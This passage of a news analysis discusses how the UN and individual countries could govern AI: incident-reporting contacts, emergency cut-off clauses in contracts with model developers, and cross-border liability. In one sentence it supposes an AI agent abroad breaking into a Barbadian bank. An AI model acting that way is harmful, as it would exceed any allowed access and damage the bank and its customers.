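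A secretary-general can propose a framework but cannot make any country join it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the UN had not chosen his successor when he spoke. The next day he told the Security Council that companies that build AI must be held accountable, as companies in aviation and medicine are (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

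The UN already has two bodies that could help. One is a scientific panel on AI, which gives every country the same evidence. In July it warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva that month. UN Secretary-General António Guterres says 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion about AI before. Neither body can inspect developers or give them orders.

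A year is very little time to set up an international body. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was not established until July 1957. The Express Tribune calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. That is a fair judgement of binding limits, but it is too gloomy about smaller steps, such as a common form for reporting incidents and an official contact in every country to receive it. With such a contact, OpenAI would not have sent its report of the Medicare breach to a public inbox. Neither the United States nor China would have to slow its research to agree to these steps.

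Smaller countries can also act without waiting for the superpowers. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants any government that buys access to a frontier model to be able to cut the model off in an emergency. A government could write that into its contracts now. Such a clause would protect ministries that use the model, but it would not stop an AI agent abroad from breaking into a Barbadian bank.

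Mottley thinks the developer should have to pay in that case. Governments that signed the Paris Call accept that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. But if a court in Barbados ordered a Californian company with no assets there to pay, the bank would probably have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment.
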